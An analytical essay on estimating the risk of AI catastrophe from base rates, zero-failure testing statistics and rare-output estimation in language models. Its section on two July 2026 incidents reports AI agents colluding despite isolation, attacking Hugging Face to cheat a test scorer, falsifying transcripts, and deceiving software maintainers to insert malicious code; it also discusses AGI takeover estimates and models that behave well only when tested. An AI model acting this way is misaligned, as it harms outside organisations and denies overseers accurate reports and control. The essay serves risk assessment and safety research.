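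The rule doesn't help when two classes only partly overlap. Suppose the applicant drives a sports car, and 10% of sports-car drivers make a claim, but the insurer has no figures for young drivers of sports cars. Reichenbach recommended making no judgement in such cases. Thorn, citing the philosopher Henry Kyburg, thinks it reasonable to conclude that the probability lies between the two classes' figures, 10% and 12%.

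Pollock's rule for combining two pieces of evidence multiplies their effects on the odds and gives about 22%, well above the range of 10% to 12%. That range implies that youth adds at most two percentage points to a sports-car driver's risk, so it is less cautious than it looks. The insurer can find out which estimate is right once enough young people have bought sports cars.

### How narrow is too narrow?

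The narrowest class that includes the applicant contains only her. The frequency of claims in that class is either 0% or 100%, and nobody will know which until the year is over. If this class took precedence over all the others, direct inference would be useless.

Kyburg avoided this by stating every frequency as a range. A narrower class then defeats a wider one only if its range leaves out some of the values in the wider class's range. The range for the applicant alone is 0% to 100%, which leaves out no values, so it can't defeat any wider class. Similarly, if the insurer has few records from the applicant's town and can say only that 3% to 30% of young drivers there make a claim, it can still use the national figure of 12%. On Pollock's account, a narrower class defeats a wider one only if the two would lead to contradictory conclusions. Thorn argues that both conditions are too permissive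 because they allow some inferences that should be defeated.

Artificial classes are also a problem. Thorn describes one made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that lived less than 12 years. Almost no member of this class reaches 12, but we can't infer anything about Flint from that. Kyburg pointed out this problem in 1961, and later theories mostly dealt with it by excluding unsuitable properties without defining which properties are unsuitable, as Pollock does in his statistical syllogism. A forecaster who compares AI only with historical episodes that ended in disaster makes a milder version of the same mistake.

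Most writers took the preference for narrower classes for granted. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, defends it by measuring accuracy. Suppose 12 of 100 young drivers will make a claim, and the insurer can't tell them apart, so it has to give all of them the same probability. If it scores its forecasts by their squared errors, the totals for 12% and 5% are:

12 × 0.88² + 88 × 0.12² = 10.56

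12 × 0.95² + 88 × 0.05² = 11.05

No other number scores better than 12%. Thorn proves this for every proper scoring rule, which is any way of scoring forecasts that gives people no incentive to misstate their probabilities.

The proof assumes that the insurer knows the exact frequency in the narrow class. If the insurer doesn't know it, Thorn suggests treating the narrow class as one of the many possible subsets of the wide class and calculating the frequency to expect in such a subset. In the simplest case, this is the same as the wide class's frequency. That is a reasonable estimate for drivers in one town, but the dispute about AI is whether we can treat it as a typical member of any wider class.

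An insurer also has thousands of customers, so it can check its forecasts and correct them for the groups where they are wrong. The first AI catastrophe is an individual case, and Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can't solve the reference class problem for individual cases, though making many predictions at once does reduce it.

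### Can another theory of probability avoid the problem?

Philosophers often treat the reference class problem as an objection to defining probability as frequency. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the other main theories also face it. For example, the classical theory counts equally possible outcomes, so the probability it gives depends on how we divide them, as happened when an analyst split "no catastrophe" into nine outcomes. Hájek accepts that some versions seem to avoid the problem, but calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave too much unexplained.

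Bayesians who try to avoid choosing a class by updating on all their evidence still need a principle that connects known chances to beliefs. Under one such principle, someone who knows the chance of an event, and nothing else relevant, should adopt that chance as their probability. Wallmann and Hawthorne (2018), in *Admissibility Troubles for Bayesian Direct Inference Principles*, found that seemingly irrelevant information can defeat such inferences.

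Gyenis and Wronski (2020) work through one of their examples in *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference*. Maria knows that two fair dice have a 1/6 chance of adding up to seven. John then tells her that he will buy her dinner if and only if the next throw is a seven. Let d be the probability Maria had given to John buying dinner, which she thought had nothing to do with the dice. Two possibilities remain. Either there is a seven and a dinner, which had a probability of d/6, or there is neither, which had a probability of 5(1 − d)/6. Her new probability of a seven is therefore:

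d / (d + 5(1 − d)) = d / (5 − 4d)

This is 1/6 only if d was exactly 1/2. If Maria had been 90% sure of a dinner, the standard calculation would now make her 64% sure of a seven, which is absurd. She should instead become less sure of the dinner and keep her probability of a seven at 1/6.

Gyenis and Wronski show that the problem remains in a richer theory that can represent probabilities of probabilities. They suspect that conditional probability may be the wrong way to model direct inference. So Bayesians also have to judge which information is relevant to a known frequency, because their mathematics doesn't determine it.

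### Comparisons for superhuman AI

In 2023, Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collected reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. He used five of them to estimate the probability that such AGI will cause human extinction by 2070.

| Reference class | Example of the evidence | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable one | Half of large animal species died out soon after humans arrived | 6.7% | 0.5% |
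| Other proposed extinction threats | Frequency of very large asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions that could have seemed threatening | None caused human extinction | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with serious defects | 1.4% of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths in recorded incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| All five, weighted | | 3.75% | 0.03% |

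He averages the estimates using the arithmetic mean, which depends mostly on the largest estimates, and the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small estimates much more influence. For instance, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric mean is about 0.1%. The geometric mean is normally smaller, but not in the AI row, because he replaced zeros with the smallest estimate above zero before calculating it.

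Freitas-Groff's averages imply that he gives about 53% of the weight to species, 38% to other extinction threats and 3% to each of the remaining three classes, though he doesn't state these weights in the text.

The row for species depends on several judgements. Humans are the only animals he knows of whose arrival caused widespread extinctions. If humans are the only relevant newcomers, the frequency of extinction among large animal species is 50%. If all eight species of great ape count as relevant newcomers, the average falls to 50% / 8, or about 6%. If all 450 or so primate species count, it falls to 0.1%. He then has to decide how fast an AI would act. Almost none of the harm would happen within 50 years if the AI took as long as early humans did, but all of it could if the AI's speed depended on how much computation it performed.

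The other classes have different weaknesses. Freitas-Groff expects the figure for other extinction threats to be too low, because an AI, unlike an asteroid, could pursue people deliberately. He treats the figure for earlier inventions as more of an upper limit, because it is based only on the absence of extinctions and depends heavily on the starting assumption. For AI systems, he fitted several standard curves to a small number of recorded deaths, and none passed a test of fit. His data also end in early 2023, before most of today's systems existed.

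He also estimated the share of humanity's resources that superhuman AI would come to control. His classes for this estimate include governments and corporations, which he regards as more intelligent in some ways than any individual. The averages are 16% and 26%, far above those for extinction. An AI that controlled many resources could use them to people's benefit, so these figures don't measure harm.

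### How often have large catastrophes happened?

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found 17 events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% per year.

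Steinhardt found that the frequency of catastrophes that kill more than 1% of the population is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share killed. An event that kills 10% should therefore be ten times rarer than one that kills 1%. Its rate would be about 0.2% per year, which gives a probability of about 5% over 25 years.

The rule can't be extended much beyond the data. For events that kill 0.1% of the population, it predicts 20 per century, but the record has only about eight. If the rule still held for events that kill 100%, humanity would face extinction about once every 5,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that humanity has survived for some 300,000 years.

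Steinhardt warns that the record is very probably biased, because the number of known catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better technology should have made less common. Historians presumably know about more of the recent events. Steinhardt therefore starts in 1500, and the starting year affects the estimated rate. All the lists together contain only 17 of the more severe events, so counting from the year 0 would give a rate of less than 0.9% per year. Starting in 1960 would also give a low rate, because famines and major wars have been much rarer since then.

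None of these catastrophes was caused directly by a new technology, which Steinhardt counts as a reason to lower the estimate for AI. But he also finds that most of the worst events involved something that could spread by copying itself, such as a disease, or groups of people who coordinated to take land or power. AI systems can copy themselves, and he expects developers could train them to coordinate in larger groups than humans can. He adds 10 percentage points for AI to the historical 5%, so two-thirds of his total comes from his own judgement.

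He also notes in his review of extinctions that most predators don't wipe out their prey, partly because they starve when prey becomes scarce. Humans were an exception because they ate many kinds of food and moved into places where animals had no defences against them. A newcomer that depends on the species it threatens is much less likely to destroy it. Today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so the comparison with species would fit better if they no longer did.

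### Dropping or reweighting a class

Someone who rejects one of Freitas-Groff's classes can recalculate his average without it. The following figures use the weights that his published averages imply.

| Classes used | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| All five, with his weights | 3.75% | 0.03% |
| All five, with equal weights | 2.6% | 0.09% |
| Without other extinction threats | 6% | 0.5% |
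| Without species | 0.4% | 0.001% |

Removing the species class divides the arithmetic mean by about nine, and removing the other extinction threats multiplies the geometric mean by about 15. The results in the table range from roughly 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 17, even though they all use the same historical data. Choosing between the two means matters as much as any choice of class, since it changes his own estimate by a factor of more than 100.

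### Are poor comparisons better than none?

One response is that no past event is relevant. Nobody has ever built something more intelligent than humans, and the frequency of asteroid impacts or car defects doesn't become evidence about AI just because someone groups them together as "threats" or "products". Freitas-Groff discusses a related complaint, called reference class tennis, that each side picks the class that suits it and they end up arguing about the same intuitions as before. He also cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that people use such comparisons to end a discussion.

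Freitas-Groff replies that the comparisons are a starting point. He cites research by Daniel Kahneman, Philip Tetlock and others which found that good forecasters usually begin with a base rate and then adjust it. This is a good reason to look for a base rate. But the research concerns questions whose answers eventually became known, and for many of those it was fairly clear what to count, so it offers less support for averaging across comparisons as different as asteroids and apes.

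His better argument is that the comparisons show what someone has to believe to defend a given estimate. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction from superhuman AI at 1 in a billion has to explain why AI is so much safer than the other proposed threats, which average about 1 in 19,000 over 50 years. Defending an estimate of 90% means explaining why AI would be more dangerous to humans than humans were to large animals, about half of whose species died out.

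A person might think that superhuman AI will not be built by 2070, or that it will be built and have no use for people. These are claims about how AI works and what its developers will do, and the frequency of past events can't confirm or refute them.

A reference class can only limit an estimate if we can also say whether AI is more or less dangerous than its typical member. If Freitas-Groff is right that the figure for other threats is too low and the one for earlier inventions is too high, the probability lies between 0.005% and 4%. This range does constrain the estimate, though its upper limit is more than 700 times its lower one. But someone who expects AI to be far more dangerous than any earlier invention has no reason to accept the 4% limit, because it comes from inventions that could not act on their own.

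## What does a record without catastrophes show?

None of the earlier inventions in Freitas-Groff's comparison caused human extinction, but he still had to estimate a probability above zero from that record. Developers face the same problem when they test an AI system many times and nothing goes badly wrong.

Suppose a developer gives an AI agent 10,000 tasks and it never takes a dangerous action. Assume for now that the outcomes are independent, that the agent has the same probability p of taking a dangerous action in each task, and that someone would notice if it did. What should the developer conclude about p?

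### Estimates from zero failures

If p is the chance of failing one trial, the chance of passing 10,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^10,000. This is less than 1 in 20,000 if p is 1 in 1,000, and 99% if p is 1 in a million. The clean record therefore nearly rules out a p of 1 in 1,000 but is hardly any evidence against a p of 1 in a million.

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have had exactly a 5% chance:

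(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

For small p, the left side is very close to e^(−10,000p). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3 in 10,000. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 3/n after n clean trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. Concluding that p has a 95% probability of being below this limit would also require a prior, a distribution over the possible values of p before the test.

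The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any trials. The chance of k clean trials in a row, averaged over those values, is 1/(k + 1). So 10,000 clean trials have a probability of 1/10,001, and 10,001 have a probability of 1/10,002. Dividing the second by the first gives a 10,001/10,002 chance of passing the next trial after 10,000 clean ones, which leaves a 1 in 10,002 chance of failing.

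Another common prior, from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Both priors work as if the developer had already seen some imaginary results. With a imaginary failures and b imaginary successes, the estimate after 10,000 clean trials is:

a / (a + b + 10,000)

Laplace's prior has a = b = 1. Jeffreys's prior has a = b = 1/2, which gives an estimate of 0.5/10,001, or about 1 in 20,000.

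Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model replaces the choice between such priors with a credal set. It fixes only the total number of imaginary results, s = a + b. If s = 2, the number of imaginary failures can range from 0 to 2, so the estimate ranges from 0 to 2/10,002 (about 2 in 10,000).

| Method | Chance of failure on the next trial | Chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
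| 95% upper limit, taken as the true rate | 3 in 10,000 | 95% |
| Laplace | 1 in 10,002 | 50% |
| Jeffreys | About 1 in 20,000 | 29% |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 2 | 0 to 2 in 10,000 | 0% to 75% |

Laplace's 50% comes from the same formula as before, which gives a clean run of 20,000 a probability of 1/20,001, about half that of a clean run of 10,000. Under Jeffreys's prior, the chance of a clean run is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 1/√2, or 71%. Both priors give a lower chance of failure than if p were known to equal the estimate. A known rate of 1 in 10,002 would produce at least one failure 63% of the time. Laplace's prior gives a lower figure because it allows for the possibility that p is much smaller.

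Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach the same result for running time in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no useful beliefs about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running another t hours without failing. That chance falls below 50% when the program will be used for longer than it was tested, as most products are. Over the next 100,000 trials, the chance of at least one failure is 91% under Laplace's prior and 70% under Jeffreys's.

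### Why testing cannot show very low rates

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below 1 in a billion per trial takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. Civil aviation faces this problem, as Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

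In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

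One advantage AI developers have over aircraft makers is that they can run many more trials. A chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day would answer about 3 billion in a month. But someone would have to check that none of those answers was a failure, and at that volume even a failure rate of 1 in a billion would mean one failure every ten days on average.

One apparent shortcut is to combine several moderately reliable parts. Butler and Finelli describe three separately written versions of a program that vote on every output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong on the same run. If each version is wrong once in a million runs and their errors are independent, a system that runs once a second will fail about once in 100 million hours. Without assuming independence, the system's chance of failing in a given hour could be anything from 0 to about 1 in 100.

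Testing whether versions of a program fail independently runs into the original difficulty, because joint failures can be too rare to observe. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times as often as independence implies. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions were unreliable enough for joint failures to appear, and these were far more common than independence implied. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can disprove independence in such programs, but can never establish it at the levels of reliability that aircraft require.

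### Starting from a few stated beliefs

A developer usually has more to go on than test results, since engineers may have inspected the design or built similar systems before. Littlewood and Strigini show how much this prior knowledge matters. After testing a system for 1,000 hours, someone can be confident in a typical running time of a million hours only if they essentially believed in that figure before the test.

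However, few engineers could honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few of their beliefs. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the result least favourable to the system. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider a simple case in which an expert is not certain of their own claim. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reviews the general method.

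For example, suppose an engineer is 90% sure that p is at most 1 in 100,000, and has no opinion about how high it is if she is wrong. Before any tests, the worst case is that the system always fails if she is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next trial could be just over 10%.

After 10,000 clean trials, how confident must she be that p is at most 1 in 10,000? The worst prior puts her 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest rate her belief allows, where a clean record has a probability of 0.905. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000. There the claim is false, but a clean record is still fairly likely, with a probability of 0.368. Bayes' rule gives:

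(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.957

So her confidence must be at least about 96%. With the same belief and record, the worst-case chance of failure on the next trial is about 1 in 72,000, compared with more than 1 in 10 before the tests. The worst-case chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 trials is about 12%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case values for the chance of at least one failure in a series of future trials.

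The worst-case prior depends on the question. The prior in the calculation above gives no probability to rates above 3 in 10,000, so an analyst who reused it to ask whether p is below 3 in 10,000 would be 100% confident that it is, when the correct worst-case confidence is 99.4%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that errors of this kind always produce unjustified optimism.

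The result depends heavily on the engineer's 90%, which she might base on her team's track record. If the team's eight earlier systems all met the target, Laplace's rule gives the ninth a 9/10 chance of meeting it. But she would need to know that all eight failed less than once in 100,000 trials, and that the new system is similar to them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. For a new kind of AI agent, 90% could easily be too high, and the method is conservative only in what it does after accepting that number.

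### When the trials are misleading

The 10,000 trials may contain much less information than 10,000 independent trials would. Suppose the agent attempted 100 tasks 100 times each, and it always does the same thing on the same task. The developer has then learned about only 100 tasks, and the 95% limit is 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to trials that may be related like this.

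The system may also have changed. If the developer tested ten successive versions 1,000 times each, the latest version has only 1,000 clean trials, which gives a limit of 3 in 1,000. Using the other 9,000 requires assuming that no update made the system more dangerous. Updates usually fix faults, but later fixes help less because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly far worse than the old one. Running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to rule this out.

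Real use may differ from the tests. If testers never tried a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, the system could fail on every such request and still have a perfect record. Its real failure rate would be 1 in 100, and no one could extrapolate from the 10,000 results to those requests. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Attackers worsen the problem because they look for inputs that testers missed.

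Finally, someone has to notice the failures. If monitoring misses half of them, the 95% limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

### Learning from near misses

When there are no accidents to count, analysts can study events that went partway to an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979 in its precursor analysis programme. Its analysts look for events, such as the failure of a backup system, that brought a reactor closer to severe core damage. They then estimate how likely each event was to end in core damage, given the safeguards that still worked.

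For example, suppose a group of reactors has run for a total of 1,000 years without core damage. Once, a backup generator failed during a power cut, and the only other generator had a 1 in 100 chance of failing too, so that event counts as 0.01 of an accident. If all the other near misses add another 0.01, the estimated rate is 0.02 accidents in 1,000 years, or 1 in 50,000 per year. The clean record alone would give only an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 per year.

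The lower figure comes from a model of how the remaining safeguards work, and it can be badly wrong. If flooding disabled the first generator, the second may have been in the same flooded room, and its chance of failure would then be much closer to 1 than to 1 in 100. Precursor analysis also can't detect a kind of accident that gives no warning.

### Two incidents in July 2026

AI agents produced two such near misses in the summer of 2026, both during tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines the first in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700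 then took part in a days-long attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, as part of an effort to cheat on the test.

Agents joined the attack after finding messages from other agents, so it is closer to a single event than to 700 independent ones. Dividing 700 by the number of agents would therefore not give a useful failure rate. The attack is still direct evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, work together when their developer meant to isolate them, and attack an outside organisation.

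It also shows that developers can't assume that an agent behaved well just because its logs show no problems. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. METR's own account is incomplete for similar reasons, since its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and lacked records of a small fraction of the activity.

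AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the second case. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
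| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The clean result for the other five models is weak evidence. Even if we treat the five as one system, 44 clean runs give a 95% upper limit of 6.6%. If each model had about nine runs, the upper limit for any one of them is 28%.

The runs were not fully independent either, because some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents sometimes broke the rules without being misled in this way. The 8% is therefore the frequency of unsanctioned action under these conditions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

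AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable. This is an example of the problem of changing versions. The actions began three days before general security monitoring raised an alert. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. After this one success, Laplace's rule would still give the reviewer a 1 in 3 chance of missing the next attempt. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow.

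| Step towards a catastrophe | Hugging Face attack | AISI tests |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts against outsiders without permission | About 700 agents, in one connected event | 10 of 122 runs, with filters off |
| Agents work together despite being separate | About 1,200 agents communicated | Some agents reused what another had left |
| The people in charge fail to stop it early | The attack lasted several days | Three days until an alert, then contained within about an hour |
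| Outside defences fail | Agents hacked Hugging Face | People stopped the most serious attempts |
| The attack causes very large-scale harm | Little evidence | Little evidence |

A precursor analysis would need a probability for the last step, and neither incident provides one. We don't know whether agents that attack a company to cheat on a test would also do something that would kill many people. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether the agents in such incidents would have been willing to do worse in other circumstances, and whether specific training caused the behaviour. One of the Hugging Face investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". That seems fair for the early steps, because these incidents showed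 that some agents will attack real organisations without being told to, which people could reasonably have doubted before.

### Do survivors undercount fatal events?

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate the risk of such catastrophes from history will therefore underestimate it. The paper focuses on natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

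In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Suppose there are 2,000 planets like Earth. About 1,000 have an eruption, and people survive on 100 of those and on all 1,000 of the others. Of the 1,100 planets that still have people, only 100, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate of the chance of events that would certainly kill everyone.

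Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this ignores the evidence from our survival. If eruptions were that common and that deadly, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

This example has 11 periods instead of one, and two kinds of planet. The chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 on dangerous planets and 1 in 11 on quieter ones. On both, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Suppose we live on one of these planets and find exactly one eruption in our past.

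| Over 11 periods | Dangerous planet | Quieter planet |
|---|---|---|
| People survive | 0.14% | 39% |
| Exactly one eruption, if people survive | 39% | 10% |
| People survive and there was exactly one eruption | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Among planets with survivors, a single eruption is about four times as likely on a dangerous planet as on a quieter one. But survival is about 280 times as likely on the quieter planet, so the combined evidence favours it by about 72 to 1, and its eruption rate matches the frequency we observed. The 10% chance of surviving an eruption doesn't affect this ratio, because it multiplies both figures in the last row equally.

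Thomas adds that a Martian who studied Earth's history would reach the same conclusion, even though the Martian would exist whether or not humans had died out. He argues that the comparison with ordinary survivorship bias is misleading. A researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 learns little about their diet from their long lives, because he would have found people that old anyway. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

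The objection's arithmetic seems right if survival counts as evidence. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and that a full answer depends on when people should match their beliefs to known chances, but he thinks the simple calculation holds. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes from humanity's 200,000 years of survival that the annual chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. A species would survive 200,000 years less than once in a million times at the first rate, and about one time in ten at the second.

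This dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids, because an AI catastrophe that killed a million people would leave billions of others to record it. The short record is a more serious limitation. Even if we treat years as independent trials of an unchanging technology, ten years without an AI catastrophe would give a 95% upper limit of 26% on the annual probability of one.

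## Can the chance of a rare failure be measured in the AI system itself?

After n trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the chance of failure, and only more trials can lower that limit. But besides running an AI model and counting failures, its developer can choose the inputs, read the numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer, and build a deliberately unsafe copy for comparison. Researchers have used all of these methods to estimate failure rates that are much too low for ordinary testing to measure.

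Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some yes-or-no property, such as "contains instructions for making a weapon", when such outputs are too rare to appear in an ordinary random sample. The estimator is given the model and a precise description of how likely each input is.

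Suppose a developer tests a model on a million random inputs. If the model fails on 1 input in 10^10, the chance of seeing any failure is 1 in 10,000. If it fails on 1 input in 10^20, the chance is 1 in 10^14. The developer will almost certainly see no failures in either case, so they can't use the test to tell the two rates apart. But over 100 billion uses, a rate of 1 in 10^10 would produce about ten failures, while a rate of 1 in 10^20 would almost certainly produce none.

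Wu and Hilton also consider a model that behaves well only when its input contains signs that it is being tested. They suggest estimating failure rates on a distribution of inputs that gives at least a tiny probability to anything the model could receive in use.

Randomness can come from the input or from how the model's output is chosen. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and the system either takes the token with the highest score or draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. Wu and Hilton use random inputs and always take the top token. Most later studies fix the question and estimate how often the random draws lead to a harmful answer.

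### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. For example, suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains two particular words, and each word independently appears in 1 in 1,000 prompts. The true failure rate is then 1 in a million. A tester who suspects these words can write 1,000 prompts in which each word appears half the time, and about 250 of them will cause a failure. Prompts with both words are 250,000 times as common in this sample as in real use, so each failure counts as only 1/250,000 of a failure. The estimate is:

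250 × (1/250,000) / 1,000 = 1 in a million

This would typically be accurate to within 5% or 6%. Ordinary sampling would need about 330 million prompts to do as well.

The estimate is right on average as long as every prompt that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing, but a single sample can be very misleading. Suppose the tester hasn't thought of a third word that also causes failures and appears in 2 prompts in a million. The true rate is then 3 in a million, but nearly every sample of 1,000 prompts will miss the third word and give an estimate of about 1 in a million. About once in 2,000 samples, the third word will appear in a prompt without the other two. That failure counts as about four failures instead of 1/250,000 of one, so the estimate jumps to 0.4%, more than 1,000 times too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*,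 call this problem under-coverage.

Testers rarely know which words matter, so they must search. Wu and Hilton's simpler method calculates how much each possible token, at each position in the prompt, tends to raise the score of the unwanted output. It then makes the most effective tokens more common. Their other method takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and spending more time on prompts where the unwanted output has a high score. This can find combinations that the simpler method misses, such as prompts that cause a failure only when their last two tokens are the same.

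### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find an input that causes the failure. Activation extrapolation, like ARC's method for random networks, doesn't require finding one. It runs ordinary inputs through the network and fits a distribution to the activations, which are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. It then calculates how often this distribution would lead to the rare output.

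The simplest version uses only the gap between the highest token score and the score of the unwanted token. Suppose the gap averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 2. The unwanted token has the highest score when the gap shrinks to zero, which is five standard deviations below the average. If the gap follows a bell curve, this happens about once in 3.5 million inputs, and a few thousand runs are enough to make the estimate. But those runs can't show whether the gap still follows a bell curve that far from the average.

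Wu and Hilton's more advanced version splits each set of activations into two parts. One part lies along a direction that matters a lot for the unwanted token, and the other contains everything else. The method then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every run, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. This assumes that the two parts are independent. With many more runs, the estimates stopped improving while they were still worse than those from importance sampling, which suggests that the assumption is wrong.

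### Results on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by commercial standards. They used eight kinds of random input, such as English words or pieces of Python code, and drew each token independently. They counted it as a failure when the model chose a particular target token next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true failure rates, and studied targets with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then limited each method to roughly 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

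The table converts their average squared errors into the factor by which a typical estimate was too high or too low.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, each token separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, whole prompts | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Activation extrapolation, bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
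| The same estimate for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |

The last row represents ordinary sampling, which would estimate zero for nearly every target. Importance sampling did best overall. Searching through whole prompts worked better on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

The best estimates were typically wrong by a factor of four or more, even after Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results using the true rates of other targets. A developer who needed these methods would not know any true rates.

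Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation extrapolation, partly because it could lead to new ways of making models safer. Developers could train a model to lower its estimated chance of failure. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, which developers already do. Extrapolation might also reduce failures that no search can find.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

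A model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an elicitation probability for each query, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test is likely to miss the worst of them.

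Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 in n queries reaches, which is roughly the highest a developer should expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that the score of Q(n) often rises linearly with log n. They fit a line to the test results and extend it to larger n.

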